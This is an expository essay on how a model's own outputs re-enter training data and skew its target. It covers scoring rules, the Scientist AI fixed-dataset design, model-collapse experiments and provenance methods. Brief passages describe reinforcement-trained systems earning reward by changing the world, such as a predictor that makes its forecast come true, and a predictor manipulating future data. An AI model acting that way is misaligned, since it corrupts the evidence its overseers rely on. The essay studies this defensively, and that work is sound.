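# Keeping training targets clean of a model's own outputs

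## The training target and how a model's own text enters it

During training, a predictor outputs probabilities, a program scores them against the records in a dataset, and an optimizer adjusts the predictor's internal numbers to improve the score. The training target is the set of probabilities that would get the best score. In some designs, that target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that the evidence supports, given how plausible each explanation was before that evidence arrived.

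A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, but some of the text comes from models, including earlier versions of itself. When those earlier versions' outputs are in the training data, they help set the new model's target. The model can then match the target perfectly and still have an error that more training on the same data will never remove.

### A posterior in miniature

Suppose a traveller wants to know whether tomorrow's ferry will be late, and has two theories. Either the ferry is reliable and runs late one day in five, or it is unreliable and runs late one day in two. Before looking at any records, the traveller gives each theory a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior, P_0.

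The dataset is three entries in the harbour log: late, on time, late. The probability of that sequence is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 if the ferry is reliable and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if it is unreliable. Multiplying each figure by its prior and rescaling so that the two add up to one gives the unreliable theory a posterior probability of about 80%. For tomorrow's crossing, the traveller averages the two theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, and gets a 44% chance of a late ferry (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2). In general, for a dataset D_n of n records, the posterior is P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n), the prior conditioned on the data.

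### Why the score has one best answer

Training needs a score that is highest on average when the forecaster reports the true 44% chance that the ferry will be late. The obvious choice, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, rewards exaggeration instead. Honest reporting scores 0.44 × 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.56 on average, or about 0.51, while saying the ferry will certainly be on time scores 0.56.

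*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that taking the logarithm of that probability fixes the fault. A forecaster who reports a probability q of lateness receives log q if the ferry is late and log(1 − q) if it is not. If the real chance is a, the expected score is a log q + (1 − a) log(1 − q). The slope of this curve, a/q − (1 − a)/(1 − q), is zero only where q equals a. The curve bends downward everywhere, so that point is its only peak. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the result along these lines. With the ferry's 44% chance of lateness, reporting 44% has an expected score of −0.686 (in natural logarithms), reporting 60% has −0.738, and reporting 20% has −0.833. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

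A score with this property is strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines this as S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every report p that differs from q, where q is the distribution of outcomes. Machine-learning developers use the same scores as training objectives because, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes, optimizing the average score over the data pushes the model's distribution towards the data's.

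But strict propriety guarantees only that the best report matches q, however q came about. In the ferry example, a chatbot trained on the harbour log helps a travel blog with two posts, and in each it invents the detail that the ferry was late again that morning. Someone collecting data files both posts as log entries. The same arithmetic on five records now puts the unreliable theory at 96% and the chance of a late ferry tomorrow at 49%, although nobody has watched another crossing. The logarithmic score is still strictly proper, but a training objective built on it now gives a model a better score for reporting 49% than for staying at 44%.

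*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) introduces the subject as a game in which a forecaster states a probability distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster receives a penalty. In the blog example, the model is the forecaster, and it wrote two of the five lines that are supposed to come from Nature.

### The fixed-dataset requirement

Scientist AI is the design that specifies most explicitly what training may depend on. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and the research organization LawZero is building it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

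The 2025 proposal uses the same calculation as the ferry example, but with vastly more theories. A theory's prior probability halves with each bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The posterior weights each theory by its prior times the probability the theory gave to the data. Nobody can compute the full sum over theories, so a neural network, Q, approximates the answer.

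*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into formal requirements. The training objective must be zero when Q agrees with P_n on every query and positive otherwise, which extends the single-best-answer property to the entire posterior. The paper defines a Predictor as honest if it approximates P_n. Under this definition, an honest Predictor can still be mistaken, because P_n can be wrong when the data are limited or the prior is bad.

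Their other main requirement is consequence invariance. The objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing among saved versions of it must contain no signal that favours or penalizes a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have happened, are predicted or are merely wanted. Every signal they use must come from the fixed dataset and the prior.

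Reinforcement learning, a common way of turning a language model into an assistant or an agent, instead strengthens whatever behaviour led to rewarded outcomes. A system trained this way can earn reward by changing the world as well as by understanding it. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game to make his prediction come true.

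*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states consequence invariance in terms of preferences, requiring each update to the model to be the same whichever outcomes one might prefer. Bengio and colleagues state it mathematically. If a reshuffling of future events leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability, training must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. The posterior has this symmetry because the reshuffling preserves the prior and cannot change D_n, which lies in the past.

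Text that an earlier model wrote is also already in the past when a developer trains its successor. A dataset full of that text therefore yields a posterior that passes the test just as well as one built from harbour logs. The property constrains what training does with a dataset, but not where the dataset came from.

### What the requirement leaves open

The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, and Bengio and colleagues want those forecasts to be accurate. Their method does not add observed consequences of a deployed answer to D_n during the current run, or use them to choose among saved versions of the model. These observations may enter a larger dataset for a later run as ordinary contextualized observations (records that attribute each claim to its source and use factual form only for measurements, computations and proofs).

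The paper's causal assumptions make the same distinction. Answers deployed by the model trained on the first n records cannot be causes of any of those records, but they can be causes of record n + 1.

One sentence in the paper's introduction sounds stricter. It rules out any loop in which a model's deployed outputs generate its training gradients (the adjustments that training makes) or in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors. LawZero's web version of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* joins the two halves with "and" instead of "or". Read broadly, a ban on outcomes shaping future Predictors would conflict with the allowance for later datasets, since new observations shape any model that learns from them. Most likely, observations may change a later model by changing what the evidence supports, but nobody may keep or discard a model based on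 whether it brought about a welcome result.

Bengio and colleagues consider whether a Predictor might try to manipulate the data that people will collect in future. They answer that the current run trains on a fixed dataset, so the Predictor would gain nothing from such manipulation. This seems right about incentives, but a target can drift without any incentive. The chatbot in the ferry example gained nothing from its two invented details, yet they moved the posterior from 80% to 96%.

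One of the four ingredients of the paper's safety argument is a neutral way of constructing the target, meaning that the prior and the dataset should serve only as inputs to the formation of beliefs. The authors assume this neutrality and do not analyze deliberate manipulation of the dataset. They also think it very unlikely that a dataset would accidentally steer deployment towards some particular effect. That is plausible, but ordinary drift can happen much more easily, because it requires only that some of a model's text return to the training data under the wrong description.

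### From one training round to the next

A developer fixes a dataset D_n, trains a Predictor towards P_n and deploys it. Users paste its answers into articles, product reviews, forum posts and code, with or without attribution. Later a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects those pages along with others. The developer adds them to D_n, fixes the enlarged dataset as D_m, and trains a successor towards P_m, a posterior that now depends partly on what the first Predictor wrote.

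Both runs followed the fixed-dataset rule, since D_n stayed fixed throughout the first and D_m throughout the second. Neither run contained a signal about consequences. The loop is visible only when the two rounds are considered together.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) treats such loops as the normal condition of deployed systems, which are repeatedly trained on newly generated data and redeployed. Hardt argues that in real settings the model's influence on the data is too large to treat as a small correction. He proves that if the outcomes keep even a weak component that does not depend on the model, suitably constrained retraining converges to the direction of that component. This is more hopeful than the view of some researchers, who expect these loops to end in model collapse, in which rare cases vanish and errors grow. Recovering the direction is not quite enough for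 a posterior, because a predictor can rank every crossing correctly by its risk of delay and still give 49% where the evidence supports 44%.

### Three entry routes

Crawlers collect a model's own text by accident. The text tends to look like a person's observation, because whoever published it had no reason to say that a model wrote it, or because the note of its origin was lost in copying. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would assert it, and each additional copy would make the fault worse and harder to correct. The effect would be the same whoever wrote the copies, and a deployed model with many users could produce a great number of them.

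Synthetic data, by contrast, enters on purpose. A developer generates text with a model and adds it to the training set, so the developer knows the text's origin and can record it at that point. How the text is used matters here. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal relies heavily on synthetic data. Its world model learns theories from observed data, while its inference machine learns to answer questions, in principle entirely from examples that the world model generates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but strong play takes a large network and a great many practice games. More practice games improve the player without changing the rules.

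Used like this, synthetic text helps the network compute what the evidence already implies without changing the posterior. If the same text is added to D_m as observations, it is treated as new evidence about the world and changes the posterior. The proposal warns that even the first, legitimate use carries a risk if the world model is overconfident, because training a predictor on its simulations may amplify even rare errors. This is one reason the designers want the world model to maintain several theories.

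The remaining route is through people who read a model's answer, believe it, and later write the claim in their own words. Because a person wrote the text, a program that looks for machine-written prose would have no basis for flagging it. A model's predictions can also influence the target by changing events. Hardt describes a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and then displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. He also mentions traffic forecasts that send so many drivers down the recommended road that they jam it. These are examples of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. The resulting records are accurate, since visitors did watch the video and the road was jammed, so discarding them as contaminated would mean losing true observations.

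### A model's own outputs and the text of other models

Here, a model's own outputs are text from the model in training or from its predecessors in the same line. Suppose a Predictor learned only from D_n and wrote a sentence with no other input. The sentence then depends only on D_n and chance. Once D_n is known, every theory about the ferry gives the sentence the same probability, so that probability cancels out in Bayes' rule. A reasoner who knew where the two blog posts came from would leave the unreliable theory at 80%. The damage came from recording the posts as sightings, which counted the original three entries a second time.

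Real outputs usually contain some information that D_n lacked. For example, if a user pastes in this morning's harbour notice and asks for a summary, the summary will contain news from the notice. Deleting everything the model wrote would delete that news too.

Text from an unrelated model is more likely to contain new information, because that model may have learned from records absent from D_n, perhaps ten years of harbour logs. But it may just as well have learned from the same three entries, and then its agreement adds no information, even if it looks independent. Considerable overlap is likely, because developers often use training data from the same public web.

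Another reason to look beyond a model's own outputs is that two model lines can train on each other's text. Suppose a company's chatbot writes a false claim, and a rival's model learns it in training and repeats it in different words. If the first company's crawler then collects the rival's version, the error returns to the first model's training data. Even a search of the company's complete records of its chatbot's outputs would not find a matching sentence.

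## What a model's own text does to the posterior it is trained towards

The two invented ferry posts are harmless to anyone who knows where they came from. The same is true of any amount of text that a model writes from its training data alone, and the proof is short.

### Why a model's own text adds no evidence

Write W for a theory of the world, D for the dataset, and Y for the text that a model produces after training on D. Bayes' rule gives

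P(W | D, Y) = P(W | D) × P(Y | W, D) / P(Y | D).

Training and writing both use random numbers. As long as those numbers have nothing to do with the ferry, P(Y | W, D) equals P(Y | D), the fraction is one, and

P(W | D, Y) = P(W | D).

This holds even if the model is inaccurate. If a badly trained model writes nonsense about ferries, that text doesn't change the posterior either, provided that the reasoner knows the model wrote it.

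Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a matching theorem for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown number, showing that samples from a model fitted to a dataset add no Fisher information to what the dataset already contains. They compare this to the bootstrap, in which statisticians resample their own data thousands of times without expecting the original error to shrink. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares generating more samples to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels without adding resolution. Extra samples can still improve an estimate by smoothing it, but the improvement comes from the generator's built-in assumptions.

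A second theorem from Dale and colleagues covers someone who has the samples but no longer has the dataset. The samples then do carry information, but never more than the dataset did. So if each model in a series learns only from the previous model's text, information about the world can never increase from one round to the next.

Imitation makes the mistake easy to commit. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model that has learned to imitate the expert, but cannot see into the boxes, picks one at random. If it then treats its own pick as the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being inside, when the correct probability is still one half. The remedy is to treat the pick as an intervention, meaning an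 event that the model caused and that is therefore no evidence of where the prize was beforehand. This requires knowing what caused what, as the paper stresses, and for text on the web that mostly means knowing who wrote it.

### When selection carries information

The derivation fails when something other than D and chance decided which text survived. Suppose the chatbot drafts a post every morning, writing "late" with its 44% probability, and an editor who can see the harbour publishes the draft only if it is true. A published "late" has probability 0.44 × 0.2 if the ferry is reliable and 0.44 × 0.5 if it is unreliable. The 0.44 cancels, leaving the evidence from the editor's check, which is equivalent to a genuine fourth log entry. The probability that the ferry is unreliable rises from 80% to 91%, as it should.

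*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) writes the extra information as I(X; S | D), what a selecting signal S reveals about the world X beyond what D already revealed. A proof checker or a test suite can make this quantity positive, which is why verification can make synthetic data useful.

The signal has to be about the world, though, and stay independent of the model. If a user asks for five answers and posts the one that matches what she saw at the harbour, she adds an observation, whereas posting the one that reads best adds information about her taste in prose. Li and colleagues also describe a judge model that inferred its own criteria for good answers and was then trained repeatedly on its own judgments. Its acceptance rate fell at every iteration until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers it was judging never changed.

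### A hundred reports and nine hundred copies

Now suppose that nobody selects the text or records its origin. A hundred people report whether a medicine gave them a headache, and ten say it did. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the posterior for the true rate has a mean of 11/102, or 0.108, and a standard deviation of 0.031. A model that has learned this posterior then writes 900 more reports, and 97 of them mention a headache, which matches the posterior mean. If a developer counts all 1,000 as reports from people, the mean stays at 0.108 but the standard deviation falls to about 0.010.

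No one else has taken the medicine. If the true rate is 0.15, the clean posterior's mean is 1.4 standard deviations too low, which is ordinary bad luck with a sample of a hundred. The contaminated posterior has the same mean but a smaller standard deviation, so the same error is now 4.3 standard deviations, which should be extremely rare.

The true rate is 0.15, so the claim that it is below 0.14 is false. The clean posterior gives that claim a probability of about 85%, and the contaminated one gives it 99.9%.

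Bengio and colleagues have a condition, epistemic caution, that is meant to rule out such overconfidence. Roughly, the Predictor must not give a probability close to 0 or 1 when P_n gives a less extreme one. The condition only compares the Predictor with P_n, so if P_n gives 99.9% because of 900 miscounted reports, a Predictor that also gives 99.9% satisfies it.

### The next round's data as a mixture

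Usually the next training round also brings in new human text. Let p be the true distribution of what people report, q_t the model after round t, and a the share of the new data that comes from people. If the rest comes from the model, the new data follow the mixture

a·p + (1 − a)·q_t.

A strictly proper score rewards the next model for matching this mixture. If the model matches it exactly, then q_{t+1} − p = (1 − a)(q_t − p), so the gap between model and world is multiplied by 1 − a each round. The headache model's error of 0.042 falls to 0.015 after ten rounds if a tenth of the data comes from people, and stays at 0.042 if none does.

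This calculation assumes unlimited data and a model that fits them exactly, and under those assumptions contamination only slows learning. Finite datasets bring three further problems, which can occur together but have different causes.

A posterior becomes overconfident when records that are not independent observations are counted as if they were. Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, show that n records, of which a fraction a are real, are as informative as about n·a² clean human samples if nobody knows which records are real, and about n·a if somebody does. With 1,000 records and a tenth of them real, that is roughly 10 clean samples compared with 100, but a posterior computed as if every record were real is as narrow as if there were 1,000.

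Drift is movement of the estimate itself. In the headache example, the model wrote exactly the expected 97 positive reports, but an actual batch would typically miss that number by about nine, which moves the mean by 0.009. The next model starts from the new mean and adds its own random error. Without fresh data, these steps add up to a random walk. If each model learns only from the latest batch, fresh data limit the variance of this walk, which settles at about five times that of a single round when a is 0.1 and 1.3 times when a is 0.5.

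A theorem of Joseph Doob describes where a Bayesian model ends up if it updates after every one of its own samples. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) use it in *Martingale posterior distributions* to draw samples from a posterior. Their example starts with ten observations from a bell curve whose true mean is 2, which give a posterior mean of 1.84. They then feed the model 1,000 of its own predictions. Each run settles on a different value, and across many runs those values are distributed like the original posterior. This is useful for sampling, but it would be disastrous as a training loop, because the model ends up certain of a number that it in effect picked at random. The headache model would typically settle about 0.03 above or below 0.108, with no uncertainty left.

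The walk has no preferred direction only if the model samples faithfully from its own probabilities. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (*FORTIFAI*, 2025) point out that common ways of generating text favour probable sequences, so even a perfect model would write too much of what is already common, and the walk would drift towards the typical.

Rare cases disappear for a simpler reason, which is that a finite sample can miss them. A side effect that one person in a thousand suffers has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 reports. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it probability zero, and no later sample from that model can include it. A Bayesian with a sensible prior would never reach zero, but each batch without the side effect would lower the probability.

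Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how much of this loss chance alone explains. Le trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained twelve more generations, each on the output of the one before. Four in five of the rarer words disappeared. A calculation from population genetics, which treats words like gene variants in a small population and has no adjustable numbers, predicted the surviving share to within 0.03 at every generation. When a tenth of each generation's text was fresh, 49% of the rarer words survived, although the fresh text contained only 15% of them. The rest had come from earlier fresh text and survived the copying.

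Drift and loss of variety can even move the usual measures in different directions. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines a well-known example in which someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous bell curve. The width shrinks to zero while the centre drifts without limit. The total error grows without bound, but only because of the drifting centre, not because of the lost tails that people usually associate with collapse.

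### The experiments that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They reported that language models and two other kinds of generative model developed irreversible defects, including the loss of the tails of the original distribution.

They used OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model with 125 million adjustable numbers. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then trained nine more generations on model output. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* described the most quoted result, in which a passage about church architecture degenerated over the generations until the last model only repeated a phrase about jackrabbits.

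The measured damage was milder than the jackrabbit example suggests. Researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average logarithmic penalty per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 47 means roughly the same uncertainty as choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in the study's 2023 preprint rises at first, then falls back and levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

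Le repeated the experiment in 2026 with a stricter design. Each generation started again from the original pretrained OPT-125m and learned from 4,000 short blocks of text. The previous generation wrote its blocks without any human prompt, so that no human text could slip in that way. Perplexity on human text began at 47, and these were the results after ten generations:

| Fresh human text in each generation | Perplexity on human text | Rare words kept |
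|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

The population-genetics calculation predicted that only 33% of rare words would survive in the first row. Le suggests that more survived probably because every generation started from the same pretrained model, which had already learned those words from other data. Successive models without that shared starting point would probably lose more.

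*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes a control that many such studies lack, a parallel line of models that kept training on real text. After five generations, the self-trained models' perplexity was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B. So the damage comes from the synthetic text rather than from continued training alone.

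### Keeping the old data

In all these experiments without fresh text, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested keeping the old data as well. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size. They then either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to the old.

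Error on held-out stories rose with every round of replacement. With accumulation it stayed level or fell, for every model size and sampling setting they tried. The accumulating models also had more data to learn from, so the team ran a version in which an entirely synthetic dataset grew at the same pace. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that it was the original stories that made the difference. (Those "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment measures faithfulness to a starting dataset, whoever wrote it.)

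For linear regression, the team could calculate the result exactly. Let σ² be the noise in each observation, d the number of inputs and T the number of observations per round. After n rounds, the expected squared error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n if data are replaced, and

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if they accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round i, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/i as much, and squaring gives 1/i².

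Accumulation keeps the error bounded, which helps prevent gibberish but still leaves the posterior overconfident. After ten rounds, the squared error is 1.55 times what it was after the first. A statistician who treated all ten batches as independent observations would expect it to have fallen to a tenth of its first-round value. The actual squared error is therefore about fifteen times the calculated one, so the typical error is about four times the stated uncertainty.

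Its one great advantage over replacement is that D is still there, so the original posterior can be recovered if someone later works out which records came from the models.

Remembering everything it ever wrote does not always protect a learner from its own outputs. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows this in an abstract game. A learner sees valid sentences of an unknown language, one at a time, and must eventually produce only new valid sentences. An opponent may replay the learner's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, in the stream. Ignoring every repeat is risky, since the opponent can also wait for the learner to guess a valid sentence and only then present it as a genuine example. Under the strictest standard of success, where a fixed number of examples must suffice for every candidate language, a learner that restricts its early outputs does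 as well as it would without the opponent. Under some looser standards, some collections of languages are learnable without replay but not with it. The game has an adversary and no probabilities, so it differs considerably from web crawling.

### Whether collapse is likely in practice

Researchers still disagree about how much of this will happen to the largest models. On the pessimistic side, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery after a collapse as nearly impossible. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, in a regression setting, that mixing in real data generally doesn't remove the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging the risk by averages over many hypothetical training histories, because a developer gets only one. In its experiment, the final model's diversity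 vanished with probability one.

Schaeffer and colleagues make the opposing case. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, some of which contradict each other. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

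They also argue that the most alarming results assume developers discard all earlier data after every training run. In practice, developers keep their old text, add to it and filter it more carefully each time. In a simple model where each generation copies frequencies from a sample of the last, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so web-scale data would allow trillions of generations of models. They predict that average error will neither explode nor grow without limit, but they expect real tail data to be lost and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

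Two of the four authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not entirely independent support for each other. Still, they seem to have the stronger case on average error. The rival results are also more compatible than they sound, because *Strong Model Collapse* counts a permanent extra error as collapse, while the accumulation result allows for that error as long as it stays bounded.

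Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to design a test that meets the realism objection. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote the entire previous dataset and the team added a fixed amount of new human text, so the share of real text fell from 100% to about 15%. They could not reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. This fits the view that the process is slow, although conditions are less harsh when developers store old human text instead of rewriting it.

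Much of this dispute does not matter for a predictor whose purpose is to report a posterior. The optimists' case concerns average error, and a model with an acceptable average error can still be far too sure of a headache rate or give almost no probability to a rare side effect. Accumulation does not repair these faults, and the optimists themselves expect them, at least for rare cases.

### Four questions for every method

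A method for dealing with a model's own text has to answer four questions.

1. Is the best answer still the posterior on evidence about the world? A method can spoil this by changing the score as well as the data. *FORTIFAI* proposes to ignore any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, on the grounds that models are unusually confident about their own text. The team reports that models then tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data. But if an event has a true probability of 0.8, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.50 under this rule, and a report of 0.91 has one of 0.48. The score is no longer strictly proper, and it rewards exaggeration.

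2. Can the model's outputs still move the target? A method may catch exact copies and miss paraphrases, or work for one training round and fail over ten.

3. How much data is lost? Every human record that a method throws away makes the posterior wider than it needs to be. If a filter deleted half of the hundred headache reports, five of them positive, the standard deviation would rise from 0.031 to 0.044.

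4. How stale is what remains? Le gives a formula for what a line of models knows when the world changes. Suppose that fresh data cover 40% of facts in each round and that models copy the rest perfectly from their predecessors. In a fixed world, the models eventually know everything. If one fact in ten changes each round, they level off at 87%, and for the other 13% they give answers that used to be true.

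## Recording the origin of text, then removing or labelling it

A learner can discount the chatbot's two ferry posts only if it has information about who wrote them. To provide that information, a developer has to record where each text came from, keep the record attached as the text spreads across the web, and use it when the next training round begins. The developer can then either remove the model's text from what the next model learns or keep it with a label naming its author.

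### What a developer can record

The most direct record is a log of everything the model writes. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) describes how to search one. A program compares a new text with every stored output and flags it if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold. An exact copy scores 1 and an edited copy scores less, so lowering the threshold catches more edited copies, but it also flags more human writing that happens to resemble something the model wrote.

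The team estimated that storing all of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take 5 terabytes a month, which would fit on a portable hard disk. One search at that scale took 130 seconds on a laptop. This is fast enough to check a single essay, but checking a billion crawled pages would take the laptop about 4,100 years. A developer cleaning a training set would therefore need a much faster, approximate search.

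Privacy is harder to solve. Krishna and colleagues warn that a public search tool that answers yes or no would let outsiders test guesses about other people's conversations. A developer who searches the log only internally avoids this, but still has to keep the conversations for as long as the text might resurface, possibly for years. Storing compact fingerprints instead of text would help when matching exact copies, but a fingerprint that can also match paraphrases has to preserve some of the meaning, and therefore some of what the user discussed.

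A log also covers only the models that its owner runs. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that nobody else can use this defence for those models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without keeping a log.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed metadata to a file, stating its origin, and the digital signature reveals tampering. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the signed-metadata measure in the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, which the European Commission dates to 10 June 2026. But the signature protects the statement of origin only while it stays attached, and pasting a paragraph into a forum copies the text without the metadata.

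According to the legal news service Mondaq, the code lets providers use logging or fingerprinting where metadata and watermarks are unreliable, for example in text. IPTC adds that this measure is optional and requires a registry. A registry shared by developers would probably work, since when Krishna and colleagues pooled the outputs of three models in one database, their search still found 94% to 96% of heavily paraphrased texts.

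Crawlers supply two more clues, the crawl date and the web address. A crawl date shows that a text existed by then, so a page saved before a model's first release cannot be that model's work. A later date proves much less, because a crawler may find an old page for the first time. The web address is easy to keep, since most training corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive that records it. But an address only identifies a website, and a forum may contain posts by both people and chatbots.

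A dataset needs a way to record that a text's origin is unclear. *FactAppeal* (2025), a scheme for annotating claims in news articles, has an empty label for cases such as "sources say", where the article doesn't specify the kind of source. Without such a label, an annotator has to guess, and a program may treat every unlabelled page as human-written.

### Following text through copies and edits

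A match between a web page and a log of the model's outputs shows that the texts are alike, but not which came first. If a chatbot quotes a harbourmaster's notice, the original notice will match the log too. A careful developer therefore compares the time of the log entry with the page's earliest crawl date before deciding that the model wrote the text.

Deduplication can destroy the record of where a text came from. Developers routinely keep one copy of repeated text and delete the rest, so if the copy they keep is an unattributed forum post, the attribution on the others is lost. Developers can prevent this by combining the origin records of all copies before deleting any. *Surprise Masking* (2026), a method for keeping private data out of models, contains a procedure that could be adapted for this. Once it has marked a sequence of text, it marks every exact occurrence in the same group.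 The newly marked passages may match others, so it repeats the search until it finds nothing new to mark.

Exact matching fails when someone rewrites the text. Krishna and colleagues tested their search of stored outputs against a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. A search based on shared words detected 96% to 98% of the paraphrases when 3,000 outputs were stored. With 15 million stored, it detected 97% for text based on books but only 80% for text based on Wikipedia.

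Length matters even more. When the team cut the paraphrases to 20 words, the search found fewer than a quarter of them, and its performance kept improving until they were around 50 words long. It would probably miss most one-line reviews and ferry posts.

A false-positive rate of 1% can also mean that most flagged pages are human. If the model wrote 1,000 of 100,000 crawled pages, a search that finds 97% of them will flag 970 of the model's pages and 990 human ones. Losing 1% of human text is tolerable if the loss is random, but this search removes the human pages that most resemble the model's output. If a program deletes one genuine "late" entry from the harbour log because it resembles the chatbot's posts, one late entry and one on-time entry remain, and the probability of the "unreliable" theory falls from 80% to 61%.

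Telling a paraphrase from an independent text on the same subject is itself a research problem. *DataDignity* (2026) introduces a benchmark for it called FakeWiki, in which a method has to find the document that supports an answer. The candidates include paraphrases of the true source and "anti-documents", which resemble it in topic or wording but don't support the answer. In the ferry example, a passenger's own post about the same crossing corresponds to an anti-document.

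### Deleting a passage or masking it

Deleting every page that contains a match is simple, but it can discard a long human article because of a few sentences from a model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared deleting whole documents with two more precise methods. One replaces the unwanted tokens with a placeholder. The other, loss masking, keeps them in the input but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them.

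The researchers wanted to train models with little knowledge of medicine while preserving as much knowledge of biology as possible. Filtering tokens limited medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to biology. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, learning medicine took over 7,000 times more compute when tokens were replaced, compared with about 30 times more when documents were deleted. Removing text by a particular author is a different task from removing text on a subject, but cutting sentences instead of pages should still have an advantage.

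A model can still learn from small amounts of text that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from scattered French phrases in English documents. When their classifiers were poor, they could compensate by lowering the threshold to discard more text, although this also removed more of the text they wanted to keep.

Loss masking saves almost no computing time. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) explains that the model must still process the whole sequence, both when it predicts and when training works backwards through the network to adjust it. Dropping a whole example skips both steps.

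### Why a model's past output is an intervention

Loss masking has a justification in the theory of interventions, which the prize-and-frog example introduced. Ortega and colleagues apply the theory to a conversation in which a user writes the words x₁ and x₃ and the model writes x₂ between them. Let θ stand for whatever the user knows and the model doesn't. If the user had written all three words, the posterior would be

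P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ).

The model generated x₂ without access to θ, so the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) must be removed. The factor for x₃ stays because the user's reaction to the model's word is evidence about θ.

Loss masking makes the same change to a training objective by dropping the penalty for mispredicting the model's words and keeping the penalty for mispredicting what people wrote after reading them. If the harbourmaster replies to the chatbot's post with a correction, the next model is trained to predict the correction, with the post still in its context.

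Ortega and colleagues show the effect of leaving the extra factor in, using a model that imitates an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has to find out which machine is best as it plays.

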